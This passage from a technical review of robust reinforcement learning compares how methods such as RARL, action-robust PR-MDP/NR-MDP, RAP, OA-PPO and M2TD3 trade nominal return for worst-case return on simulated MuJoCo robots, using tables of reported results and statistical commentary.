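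In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) re-implemented RARL on both PPO and TRPO as part of a library of 17 robust methods. They pooled results from 14 robust methods across 220 kinds of perturbation, scored on a common scale. The robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes but only 5.1 under the strongest, whereas one might expect robust training to fall behind in nearly normal conditions and pull ahead in harsh ones. The pooled results cover many different algorithms, including some that learn from fixed datasets, so they can't show whether RARL follows the same pattern.

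Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, report performance without disturbance, using 20 runs per method. In their method, CoDRA, the adversary maximizes the ratio of the damage it does to the squared force it applies. A harder push raises this ratio only if the damage grows proportionally faster than the squared force. They score controllers by a running penalty for leaning, drifting and effort, so lower is better.

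On InvertedPendulum without disturbance, plain DDPG scored 0.61, RARL 0.59 and CoDRA 1.91. Under a constant push more than twice as strong as any in training, DDPG scored 28.8, RARL 28.5 and CoDRA 34.1. RARL's adversary thus made little difference in either case. CoDRA's higher scores look worse, but Lee and Lee found that its differences from the best method were not statistically significant, given how much the runs varied.

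The results were quite different on the harder InvertedDoublePendulum, which has two links to balance and a penalty of 10 for a fall. With no disturbance, CoDRA scored 0.08, about 30 times better than DDPG. A gap that large suggests that plain DDPG had not mastered the task even in normal conditions and presumably still fell in some episodes. Lee and Lee also trained DDPG with random pushes in place of an adversary. This controller also beat plain DDPG on the undisturbed task, though it did not match CoDRA, so part of the nominal gain came from training with pushes, whether or not an adversary chose them.

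## Interference with the robot's commands: action-robust training

RARL's designers had to choose where on each robot the adversary could push, and that choice may explain some of RARL's success. An adversary that alters motor commands requires no such choice, because it acts through the joints the policy already controls. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proposes two methods of this kind and reports that both usually raised nominal return. A 2025 study that re-ran both methods found large losses in nominal return instead, but none with its own new method.

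### Two ways to interfere

At each step the policy $\pi$ issues a command $a_t$ and the adversary $\bar\pi$ issues a command $\bar a_t$. In the probabilistic version, called PR-MDP, chance decides whose command reaches the motors:

$$a^{\text{exec}}_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha\\ \bar a_t & \text{with probability } \alpha\end{cases}$$

In the noisy version, NR-MDP, the motors receive a blend at every step:

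$$a^{\text{exec}}_t=(1-\alpha)\,a_t+\alpha\,\bar a_t$$

In both PR-MDP and NR-MDP, as in RARL, the policy is trained to maximize its return against the worst adversary. In these formulas $\alpha$ is the adversary's share of control. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS), which also scores NR-MDP, uses $\alpha$ for the policy's share. Tessler and colleagues compare PR-MDP to sudden shoves and NR-MDP to a constant force, such as extra weight. With $\alpha=0.1$, the PR-MDP adversary has full control for about 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The NR-MDP adversary can only weaken or distort each command. If the policy outputs full torque (+1) and the adversary outputs −1, the joint receives 0.8.

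Like RARL's force limit, $\alpha$ controls how pessimistic the policy becomes. In PR-MDP the value of a state under optimal play is

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of executing $a$ and then facing the adversary again. The policy can do nothing about the steps it loses, so it simply picks the command with the highest $Q$. Its caution comes from the lower value that $Q$ assigns to precarious states.

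A small $\alpha$ can change the learned behavior a lot. As an invented example, suppose a fast gait earns 3 points per step but falls at the first bad command, ending the episode, while a careful gait earns 2 points per step and loses only the points for that step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no interference, the fast gait has a discounted return of 300 and the careful one 200. At $\alpha=0.01$, the returns are 149 and 198. The careful gait becomes the better choice at about $\alpha=0.005$, so training against an adversary that controls about one command in 200 is enough to reduce the policy's nominal return by a third.

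Tessler and colleagues prove that PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while NR-MDP may require a randomized one. Their example has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and reward $a^2$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a policy that always plays 1 can get as little as $(0.9-0.1)^2=0.64$. A policy that picks 1 or −1 by coin toss averages at least 0.81, because the adversary has to act without seeing the toss. Their experiments use deterministic networks, which could miss the NR-MDP optimum even with perfect training.

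### The 2019 experiments

Tessler and colleagues built both versions on DDPG and tuned them on Hopper alone, trying five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, several ratios of policy updates to adversary updates, and three kinds of exploration noise. They trained each configuration five times and tested each final policy for 100 episodes with changed masses and no adversary. PR-MDP did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. NR-MDP was often competitive but showed no clear pattern. They chose $\alpha=0.1$ for both, with ten policy updates per adversary update for PR-MDP and one for NR-MDP.

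Tessler and colleagues then applied these settings to other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. In most of them, both robust versions beat plain DDPG, whether the test changed the robot's mass, replaced some commands with random ones or changed nothing. They plot these returns without tabulating them, so the size of the nominal gain is uncertain. The extra tuning on Hopper favored the robust methods there, but it can't explain their gains on tasks with no further tuning. Those gains are more likely because plain DDPG fell well short of the optimum.

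PR-MDP beat the baseline even without exploration noise, which suggests that the adversary's commands made the robot try actions it would otherwise have missed. When the researchers kept the robust updates but collected data without the adversary's interference, PR-MDP lost its advantage. NR-MDP kept most of its advantage, so its gain seems to come from the update rule.

On InvertedPendulum, unlike on the other tasks, PR-MDP did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit a pendulum, or that an adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ may be too strong for the policy to learn to balance the pole at all. The second explanation is plausible because even a small tilt ends the episode, leaving little room to recover from a run of adversarial commands.

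### Adding noise to the updates

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) blame the training algorithm. They illustrate the problem with the game $f(\theta,\phi)=\theta^2\phi^2-\theta\phi$, in which the protagonist picks $\theta$ to raise $f$ and the adversary picks $\phi$ to lower it. The solution is $\theta=\phi=0$, where $f=0$. But both players' gradients also vanish on the curve $\theta\phi=0.5$, where $f=-0.25$. Gradient steps leave $\theta$ unchanged there, even though the protagonist could raise $f$ by moving $\theta$ in either direction. Players who start with $\theta\phi$ above 0.5 and follow their gradients in small steps get stuck on this curve.

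Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\,\xi,$$

where $J$ is the protagonist's expected return, $\eta$ the step size, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\xi$ a standard normal draw. The adversary's update has the opposite gradient sign. The noise knocks the players off the curve, and on average they move closer to the solution.

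Kamalaruban and colleagues tested this on NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$, using eight MuJoCo tasks and five runs per task. Their method kept more return than gradient training when mass or friction changed, and it did well on InvertedPendulum. So an adversary of that strength doesn't make the pendulum unlearnable, at least when it only blends its command with the robot's. But the researchers tuned the noise separately for each task, so the result is also consistent with the Hopper settings being the problem. They tried 24 noise settings per task for their own method and only six for gradient training, which gave their method an advantage.

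Kamalaruban and colleagues also removed the adversary and kept only the noisy updates. The resulting policies were at least as robust as those from gradient training with an adversary, so some of the robustness came from better exploration of possible policies rather than from pessimism. The researchers plot returns but give no table of nominal returns, and they warn that an overly conservative $\alpha$ can lower performance.

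### Several adversaries

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues suspected that a single adversary was too predictable. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, they describe a robot walking east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. A single deterministic adversary always chooses the same wind in a given state, so the robot learns to lean into the wind. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall, which is one way adversarial training could reduce nominal return.

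The RAP method trains several adversaries and draws one at random for each episode. The adversary's command, limited to ±0.25, is added to the policy's own, which is limited to ±1. As a check for overfitting, policies were paired with adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very poorly against those from other runs, while policies trained against three performed well against both.

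They then tested PPO, DR and RAP with no adversary on two sets of changed physics. The first set varied mass and friction over a grid, and they also used it to choose training settings. The second set gave different body parts different friction. The table shows mean returns over ten runs.

| Task and test | PPO | DR | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, grid | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
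| Hopper, body parts | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah, grid | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| HalfCheetah, body parts | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, grid | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant, body parts | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

None of these figures is a nominal return. The HalfCheetah and Ant grids don't contain the nominal task, since they scale friction by 0.1 to 0.9 and the default is 1. The Hopper grid is centered on the default, but the 73% gain from three adversaries is over a very weak PPO baseline. That baseline averages only 1,182, little more than a Hopper would collect by standing still.

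The averages also obscure failures on individual tests. On five of the eight body-part tests for Hopper, training against three adversaries gave returns between 2,080 and 2,240, but on the other three tests it gave about 600, close to plain PPO. DR stayed between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight. On HalfCheetah, DR failed instead, because it learned to run on slippery ground at the expense of performance in other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed DR's friction range to 0.5–1.5, it became the most robust method on HalfCheetah.

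### A critic that assumes interference

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, dispensed with the adversary network. Their method, OA-PPO, adds to PPO a second critic that estimates return under the worst small change $\delta$ to every future command:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big]$$

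The limit $\epsilon$ applies to each motor separately, and was 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on Walker and Hopper, where commands run from −1 to 1. A short gradient search finds the worst $\delta$. The policy then learns from a weighted score,

$$\omega\,A(s,a)+(1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta^*),$$

where $A$ measures how much better than average the action is on the nominal task, $\delta^*$ is the worst change the search found, and $\omega$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. OA-PPO should lose less nominal return than the 2019 methods for two reasons: about half the weight is on nominal performance, and the robot practises with no interference, since the attacks exist only in the critic's calculations.

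Nie and colleagues trained at least ten policies per method. The table gives mean returns with standard errors. The strongest attack trains a new critic for each finished policy and uses it to find the most damaging changes.

| Task | Method | Nominal | Random changes | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 2,964 ± 232 | 2,429 ± 242 | −114 ± 217 |
| Ant | OA-PPO | 3,135 ± 245 | 2,588 ± 225 | 523 ± 210 |
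| Walker | PPO | 4,324 ± 351 | 4,283 ± 320 | 1,319 ± 425 |
| Walker | OA-PPO | 4,705 ± 283 | 4,650 ± 172 | 1,936 ± 381 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,180 ± 214 | 2,916 ± 329 | 1,473 ± 170 |
| Hopper | OA-PPO | 3,413 ± 208 | 3,379 ± 159 | 2,575 ± 144 |

OA-PPO's measured nominal return is higher by 6% on Ant, 9% on Walker and 7% on Hopper. Each gain is smaller than one standard error of the difference, and the data are also consistent with a loss of 10% or more on any single task. The average gain over the three tasks is about 7% with a standard error of 6%, which makes an average loss above 5% unlikely but doesn't establish a gain. The benefit under the strongest attack is clear on Hopper (4.9 standard errors), borderline on Ant (2.1) and uncertain on Walker (1.1).

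Tuning may account for part of OA-PPO's lead, since Nie and colleagues adjusted $\epsilon$ and $\omega$ for each task. The right balance may well vary between tasks. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), which presents a method for commands that are too strong or too weak throughout an episode, also raises this possibility but leaves treating the trade-off explicitly to future work.

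### Repeated runs and stronger adversaries

Nie and colleagues also built their method on TD3. For comparison, they re-ran the two 2019 methods, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, with the originally recommended settings and reported whichever scored higher. Each cell below gives the nominal return, then the return under the strongest attack.

| Task | TD3 | PR/NR-MDP | OA-TD3 | Nominal cost, PR/NR-MDP | Nominal cost, OA-TD3 |
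|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 | 87% | −12% |
| Walker | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 34% | −20% |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 | 9% | −15% |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 | 85% | −24% |

The 2019 methods lost least on Hopper, the task Tessler and colleagues had tuned them on. On Ant and HalfCheetah they scored far below TD3 even under attack, so they lost nominal return there without becoming more robust. If the re-run kept the original DDPG, some of the loss comes from comparing it with the stronger TD3. Even so, the nominal gain found in 2019 doesn't hold against a good modern baseline.

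OA-TD3's largest nominal gain, on HalfCheetah, is 3.4 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. But its return under the strongest attack there is barely above TD3's, and TD3 trained with plain random noise on its commands also reached 11,167 on the nominal task. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from better training in general. OA-TD3 also needs a correction for conflicts between its nominal and robust goals. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the correction removes the part of each that opposes the other. Without it, OA-TD3's nominal return was within about 7% of TD3's on every task, and slightly lower on Hopper.

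Training against a stronger adversary can lower nominal return again. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) compares NR-MDP policies trained with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.2$. With the weaker adversary, return in the training environment was about the same as with standard training. The stronger one lowered it markedly on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but improved relative performance on most tasks when the robot's mass changed. Between these values, return generally fell as $\alpha$ rose, though not steadily, which led Liu and colleagues to propose adjusting the adversary's strength during training. However, they define average performance as return with the adversarial perturbation present, so part of the drop may come from the perturbation during testing rather than a loss of nominal return.

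Stronger attacks at test time reduce the gain from robust training but leave nominal return unchanged. Nie and colleagues trained Walker policies with $\epsilon=0.2$ and attacked them at four strengths. OA-TD3 scored 4,099 and TD3 2,492 at 0.1, 1,172 and 740 at 0.2, and 351 and 95 at 0.4. OA-TD3 scored higher at every strength, but at 0.2, the strength used in training, it kept only a quarter of its nominal return. The true worst case may be lower, because the attack relies on an approximate critic that follows the same rule as OA-TD3's own. An adversary trained by trial and error against the frozen policy, like the one Wu and colleagues used for pushes, might find weaknesses that this attack misses.

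## Worst-case masses and friction: M2TD3 on 19 tasks

Tanabe and colleagues designed M2TD3 mainly for errors that last a whole episode, such as a wrong mass or friction coefficient in the simulator, rather than for pushes or commands that change during it. Across 19 tasks with such lasting errors, M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than DR on 13 and a lower average-case return on 13. The paper's tables give no nominal return for either method, but bounds inferred from its other results imply a large nominal loss for M2TD3 on HalfCheetah and a nominal gain on Ant, where the TD3 baseline was weak.

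### How M2TD3 trains a policy

Let $\omega$ stand for the robot's physical parameters. M2TD3's critics take $\omega$ as an input alongside the state and the action, so $Q(s,a,\omega)$ estimates the return from action $a$ in state $s$ if the robot keeps the parameters $\omega$ from then on. The policy $\mu_\theta$ still receives only the state, since nobody could tell it the true mass of a real robot. Training repeats four steps:

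1. At the start of each episode, draw $\omega$ from a sampler and run the policy, with exploration noise, on a robot with those parameters. Store every transition together with its $\omega$.
2. After each simulator step, take 100 stored transitions and move both critics towards the target
$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_{\phi'_i}\big(s',\,\mu_{\theta'}(s')+\epsilon_a,\;\omega+\epsilon_\omega\big).$$
This is TD3's target with $\omega$ added. The small noise $\epsilon_\omega$ keeps the estimates smooth across similar masses.
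3. On every second step, score five candidate worst cases $\hat\omega_1,\dots,\hat\omega_5$ by the critic's average estimate over the 100 sampled states,
$$J(\theta,\hat\omega_k)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}Q_{\phi}\big(s_i,\mu_\theta(s_i),\hat\omega_k\big),$$
and pick the candidate with the lowest score.
4. Move the policy up the gradient and that candidate down it, both from their current values:
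$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\lambda\nabla_\theta J,\qquad \hat\omega_k\leftarrow\hat\omega_k-\lambda\nabla_{\hat\omega_k}J.$$

With a single candidate, the search could settle on one bad setting while the policy failed at another. On HalfCheetah with uncertain friction, the coefficient that gave the lowest return kept switching between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. Five candidates can cover several such settings if they stay apart. M2TD3 therefore randomly redraws any candidate that comes within 0.1 of another or has been the worst in at most 5% of recent updates.

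Tanabe and colleagues tested these choices on InvertedPendulum with an uncertain pole mass. With five candidates and the 5% rule, the worst-case return was 822. It fell to 577 with a single candidate, and to 541 with five candidates but without the 5% rule. Each drop is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the evidence that either feature helps is suggestive at best.

The sampler in step 1 determines which robots the policy trains on. For the first 100,000 steps, it draws uniformly from the whole range. After that, it draws from normal distributions around the five candidates, favoring the candidates that have most often been the worst. The spread of these distributions shrinks from half the width of the range to a twentieth of it by the middle of training. In the second half, the policy trains on the default robot only if the default lies near a candidate. DR draws from the whole range throughout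 training.

### A softer and a harsher worst case

SoftM2TD3 updates the policy on a weighted average of the five candidates' scores instead of the lowest one. Each candidate's weight is the share of recent updates in which it was the worst. The method is therefore close to M2TD3 when one candidate is nearly always the worst, and closer to DR when all five are the worst about equally often. Tanabe and colleagues hoped that the softer objective would be easier to optimize, but SoftM2TD3 beat M2TD3 on only nine of the 19 tasks by worst-case return, and on nine by average-case return.

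M3DDPG differs in its critic's target. Leaving out the noise and the second critic, the two targets are

$$\text{M2TD3: } r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\mu(s'),\omega\big)\qquad\text{M3DDPG: } r+\gamma\min_{\omega'}Q\big(s',\mu(s'),\omega'\big).$$

M2TD3 keeps the same $\omega$ from one step to the next, while M3DDPG substitutes the worst parameters anew at each step. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a fast gait alternates between push-off and landing. Push-off earns 3 points on sticky ground and 1 on slippery ground, and landing earns the reverse. The gait averages 2 points per step on either surface, but an adversary that can switch surfaces between steps would reduce that to 1. M3DDPG's objective would therefore favor a careful gait that earns 1.5 points at every step on either surface, even though its nominal and worst-case returns are both a quarter lower than the fast gait's.

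This extra pessimism arises because the ranges of mass and friction in these tasks don't form a rectangular uncertainty set. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, cite a 2005 theorem by Iyengar that a changing adversary can do no more harm than a fixed one if the set is rectangular and the policy uses only the current state. When the set isn't rectangular, a changing adversary can do more harm, as it does to the fast gait.

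M3DDPG only approximates the minimum over $\omega'$. According to *ROMAX* (2021), it takes a single gradient step, which may reach only a nearby bad setting, so its pessimism is milder than the formula suggests. That pessimism still had a large effect. Because M3DDPG uses DDPG, the fair comparison is with the DDPG version of M2TD3. On HalfCheetah with uncertain friction, that version had a worst-case return of 2,240 and an average return of 3,500, compared with −130 and 1,010 for M3DDPG. M3DDPG had the lower average-case return on 18 of the 19 tasks.

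### The design of the experiments

The number in a task's name is the number of uncertain parameters. Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, HumanoidStandup and Walker each come in versions 1, 2 and 3, and InvertedPendulum in versions 1 and 2. The other two tasks have narrower parameter ranges.

| Task | Uncertain parameters | Range | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | Torso mass | 0.1–3.0 | 0.33 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | Friction | 0.1–4.0 | 0.4 |
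| Hopper 1 | Friction | 0.1–3.0 | 1.0 |
| Hopper 3 | Friction; torso mass; thigh mass | 0.1–3.0; 0.1–3.0; 0.1–4.0 | 1.0; 3.53; 3.93 |
| Walker 1 | Friction | 0.1–4.0 | 0.7 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | Friction | 0.1–3.0 | 0.4 |
| Small Hopper 1 | Friction | 0.1–2.0 | 1.0 |

On HalfCheetah 1, 92% of the friction range is above the default. On Hopper 2 and 3, the default torso mass of 3.53 is outside the range, which has a maximum of 3.0 in both training and testing.

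Tanabe and colleagues trained ten policies per method and task. They took ten evenly spaced values of each uncertain parameter and ran each policy for 30 episodes at every combination, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 settings for tasks with one, two or three uncertain parameters.

M2TD3 and DR both trained for 2 million steps on tasks with one uncertain parameter, 4 million with two and 5 million with three. For plain TD3, trained on the default robot, the paper gives one nominal return per robot but no separate training length. The official code, akimotolab's *M2TD3 and SoftM2TD3*, includes only those two algorithms, so it doesn't show TD3's training length either. TD3 presumably trained for at least 2 million steps, which would match the tasks with one uncertain parameter.

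### Worst-case and average-case returns

The worst-case returns, with standard errors, were as follows.

| Task | TD3 | DR | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 2,220 ± 500 | 3,510 ± 80 | 3,840 ± 100 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | −340 ± 40 | 3,190 ± 80 | 3,140 ± 100 |
| Hopper 1 | 400 ± 20 | 528 ± 255 | 621 ± 45 |
| Hopper 3 | 140 ± 30 | 210 ± 35 | 284 ± 25 |
| Walker 1 | 680 ± 120 | 2,190 ± 400 | 2,830 ± 390 |

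The next table gives the average-case returns, next to TD3's return on the nominal task.

| Task | TD3, nominal | TD3, average | DR, average | M2TD3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 3,020 ± 150 | 2,760 ± 500 | 5,250 ± 100 | 4,510 ± 80 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 10,200 ± 200 | 2,790 ± 220 | 5,930 ± 180 | 3,890 ± 60 |
| Hopper 1 | 3,010 ± 190 | 2,390 ± 140 | 2,570 ± 150 | 2,680 ± 110 |
| Hopper 3 | 3,010 ± 190 | 1,150 ± 140 | 1,500 ± 70 | 850 ± 70 |
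| Walker 1 | 4,080 ± 160 | 3,120 ± 200 | 3,590 ± 260 | 3,700 ± 310 |

On HalfCheetah, TD3 scored 10,200 on normal ground, averaged 2,790 over the range of friction, and ran backward or barely moved at the worst setting. M2TD3 and DR both raised the worst case by about 3,500 points. Their worst cases are indistinguishable, but M2TD3's average is 34% lower than DR's, so its focus on the worst case brought no benefit on this task. Zouitine and colleagues, who also found that DR did well on HalfCheetah in their RRLS suite, suggest that the task may not need a conservative value function. This would fit the rule that a fall doesn't end a HalfCheetah episode.

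On Ant 1, M2TD3 scored 330 points higher than DR in the worst case (2.6 standard errors) but 740 points lower on average. On Walker 1 and Hopper 1, the differences between M2TD3 and DR are within the noise. DR's worst case on Hopper 1 has a large standard error, 255 on a mean of 528. Nine policies at about 270 and one at about 2,800 would produce these figures, so perhaps one DR run learned to hop at every friction and the others did not.

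M2TD3 performs poorly on Hopper 3. Its worst-case return of 284 is double TD3's but less than a Hopper would collect by standing still for 300 steps, so the robot falls early. M2TD3's average return is also 43% lower than DR's and 26% lower than TD3's.

### Limits on the nominal returns

Wherever the range includes the default robot, the worst-case returns of M2TD3 and DR set a ceiling on their nominal cost.

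| Task | Highest possible nominal cost, DR | Highest possible nominal cost, M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | −16% | −27% |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 69% | 69% |
| Hopper 1 | 82% | 79% |
| Walker 1 | 46% | 31% |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 34% | 48% |
| Small Hopper 1 | −14% | 4% |

These ceilings use average returns and assume that a policy does no worse at the default setting than at the worst of the ten tested settings. The default usually falls between two tested settings, so a policy could in principle do worse there than at all ten, but such a sudden dip seems unlikely when returns on either side are both fine.

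For HalfCheetah 1, the paper's plots also give lower bounds on the nominal losses. One tracks M2TD3's return during training at ten friction values, including 0.5, which is close to the default of 0.4. Its scale has a mark every 1,000 points and stops at 4,000, so no curve reaches 5,000. TD3 scored 10,200 on the default, so M2TD3's nominal return was roughly 50–70% lower. A second plot compares the final policies of all the robust methods at each friction value. Its marks are 2,000 points apart and stop at 6,000, so DR's return stayed below 8,000, and its nominal return was at least about 22% lower than TD3's. These are by far the clearest nominal losses in the study.

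The ceilings on Hopper 1 and Walker 1 are too loose to be much use, but a rough estimate is possible. M2TD3's mean return over the nine settings other than its worst is about 2,910 on Hopper 1 and 3,800 on Walker 1. If the default friction resembles those nine settings, M2TD3 gave up about 3% of its nominal return on Hopper 1 and 7% on Walker 1, and neither loss is distinguishable from zero.

### Why Ant looks like a free gain

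On Ant 1, the robust policies scored higher on their worst tested robot than TD3 did on the robot it trained on. M2TD3's worst-case return was 820 points (4.5 standard errors) above TD3's nominal return, and DR's was 490 points (2.9 standard errors) above it. Their average returns of 4,510 and 5,250 are higher still, but these come mostly from robots with heavier torsos than the default and don't estimate nominal return.

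Training time is an unlikely explanation. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), TD3 averaged 3,942 on Ant after only 1 million steps, and TD3's original paper reported 4,372, so the baseline of 3,020 was low. The baseline's scores on the other robots were normal, at 10,200 on HalfCheetah and 3,010 on Hopper, against 10,574 and 3,226 in the 2025 comparison. *RN-D* (2026) measures new algorithms against the same three 2025 scores.

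TD3 is erratic on Ant. The 95% interval around 3,942 runs from 2,912 to 4,972, so ten mediocre runs could average 3,020. Against a baseline of 3,942, M2TD3's floor of 3,840 would not show a gain. TD3 also falls well short of what is possible on this robot, since the best algorithm in the 2025 comparison scored 8,509 in the same million steps. Training on varied torsos may have helped M2TD3 and DR close some of that gap, but the result is better evidence of TD3's shortfall on Ant than of how much nominal return robustness sacrifices.

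### Narrower ranges

The two small tasks exclude the highest friction values. On these tasks, DR beat M2TD3 in both worst-case and average return.

| Task | Return | TD3 | DR | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | Worst case | 30 ± 110 | 6,760 ± 180 | 5,270 ± 120 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | Average | 3,730 ± 290 | 8,110 ± 170 | 6,000 ± 150 |
| Small Hopper 1 | Worst case | 2,840 ± 220 | 3,420 ± 110 | 2,880 ± 320 |
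| Small Hopper 1 | Average | 2,970 ± 210 | 3,440 ± 100 | 2,960 ± 310 |

DR's lead in the worst case is 6.9 standard errors on HalfCheetah but only 1.6 on Hopper. If both methods optimized their objectives perfectly, DR could never lead, because M2TD3's objective is the worst case. Tanabe and colleagues consider DR's lead a limitation of M2TD3 and attribute it to the difficulty of max-min optimization. When return hardly varies over the range, a policy with a high average also has a high worst case, and the average is easier to optimize. DR's policies on Small Hopper 1 fit this description, with a worst case only 20 points below their average.

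A standard Hopper policy trained with TD3 fails when friction is very high. Its worst-case return was 2,840 on Small Hopper 1, where friction went up to 2.0, but only 400 when the range extended to 3.0. Lowering friction to a tenth of normal did little harm.

The HalfCheetah results allow an estimate of what a wider range costs under mild conditions. Seven of the ten test settings on HalfCheetah 1 have friction below 3.0. The other three each contribute at least the worst-case return of 3,140 to M2TD3's total, so the seven milder settings average at most

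$$\frac{10\times 3{,}890-3\times 3{,}140}{7}\approx 4{,}210.$$

M2TD3 policies trained only on friction up to 3.0 averaged 6,000 over nearly the same conditions. Including the highest-friction quarter of the range in training therefore lowered M2TD3's return on the rest by about 30% or more. The same calculation for DR gives at most 7,100 against 8,110, a loss of at least 12%. Adding extreme settings to the uncertainty set thus reduces return under ordinary conditions even if the robot never meets those extremes, and on this task it reduced M2TD3's return more than DR's.

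### How much of the loss was avoidable

A low average may be unavoidable when the worst case is good, or M2TD3 may have found a poor policy. A method that does better on both would suggest the second explanation. Zouitine and colleagues propose such a method, IWOCS, in their 2024 paper on static problems and test it on 11 of the same tasks.

IWOCS trains policies one at a time instead of using a two-player game. It starts from a DR policy, searches for the setting where that policy does worst, and trains an ordinary SAC policy on that setting alone. It then searches for the worst setting for the controller that combines the policies so far, trains another SAC policy there, and so on for three or four rounds. The finished controller keeps all these policies and, at each step, applies the one whose critic predicts the lowest return, as a cautious estimate of which robot it is controlling. Policy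 training used 4 or 5 million steps in total, as for M2TD3, but the searches required extra episodes.

| Task | M2TD3, worst | IWOCS, worst | M2TD3, average | IWOCS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 900 | 5,440 | 5,530 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,610 | 1,810 | 4,350 | 6,260 |
| Hopper 2 | 533 | 3,268 | 2,510 | 3,730 |
| Hopper 3 | 284 | 1,266 | 850 | 3,340 |
| Walker 3 | 1,940 | 3,890 | 4,270 | 5,860 |

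IWOCS had a higher average than M2TD3 on ten of the 11 tasks, and a higher worst case on six of those ten but on no others. These comparisons use raw returns because the paper's normalized scores for Ant 3 are unreliable. They appear to treat TD3's average of 316 as 3,160. M2TD3's worst-case performance on Hopper and Walker therefore did not require its low returns there. On Ant 2, M2TD3's worst case was far better than that of IWOCS.

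Part of IWOCS's advantage comes from its learning algorithm. Plain SAC, trained only on the default robot, had a worst-case return of 1,400 on Hopper 2 and 580 on Hopper 3, both more than twice M2TD3's.

IWOCS also has information that M2TD3's policy lacks. Each of its SAC policies comes with a model of the robot it trained on, and the controller can select a policy only if that model correctly predicted the result of the previous action. If no model did, the controller uses the DR policy. A wrong prediction gives some information about the robot's mass or the ground's friction, so IWOCS can adapt during an episode.

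## Standard test suites: RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium

Researchers who propose a robust method usually choose the perturbations for its tests themselves, which makes results hard to compare across papers. Two suites now offer shared tests. RRLS (2024) changes the physics of six MuJoCo robots or pushes on them, and Robust-Gymnasium (2025) applies many more kinds of disturbance to over 60 tasks. Their papers report many results for return under perturbation but few that show how much nominal return is lost through robust training. The RRLS paper tabulates no returns on the undisturbed default robots, and only one experiment in the Robust-Gymnasium paper includes undisturbed returns for policies trained with disturbance. An indirect comparison suggests, however, that NR-MDP, which had the lowest scores in RRLS, lost little or no return on most of the default robots.

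### What RRLS contains

RRLS covers Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, HumanoidStandup, InvertedPendulum and Walker. Zouitine and colleagues took its ranges of masses and friction from the 2022 study of M2TD3, with up to three uncertain parameters per robot (two for InvertedPendulum). The one exception is friction on HalfCheetah 1, which stops at 3.0 in RRLS and at 4.0 in the 2022 study, so scores on that task aren't comparable between the two. The three-parameter sets are the same in both.

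| Task | First range (default) | Second range (default) | Third range (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 3 | Torso mass 0.1–3.0 (0.33) | Front left leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.04) | Front right leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.06) |
| HalfCheetah 3 | Friction 0.1–4.0 (0.4) | Torso mass 0.1–7.0 (6.36) | Back thigh mass 0.1–3.0 (1.53) |
| Hopper 3 | Friction 0.1–3.0 (1.0) | Torso mass 0.1–3.0 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1–4.0 (3.93) |
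| HumanoidStandup 3 | Torso mass 0.1–16.0 (8.32) | Right foot mass 0.1–5.0 (1.77) | Left thigh mass 0.1–8.0 (4.53) |
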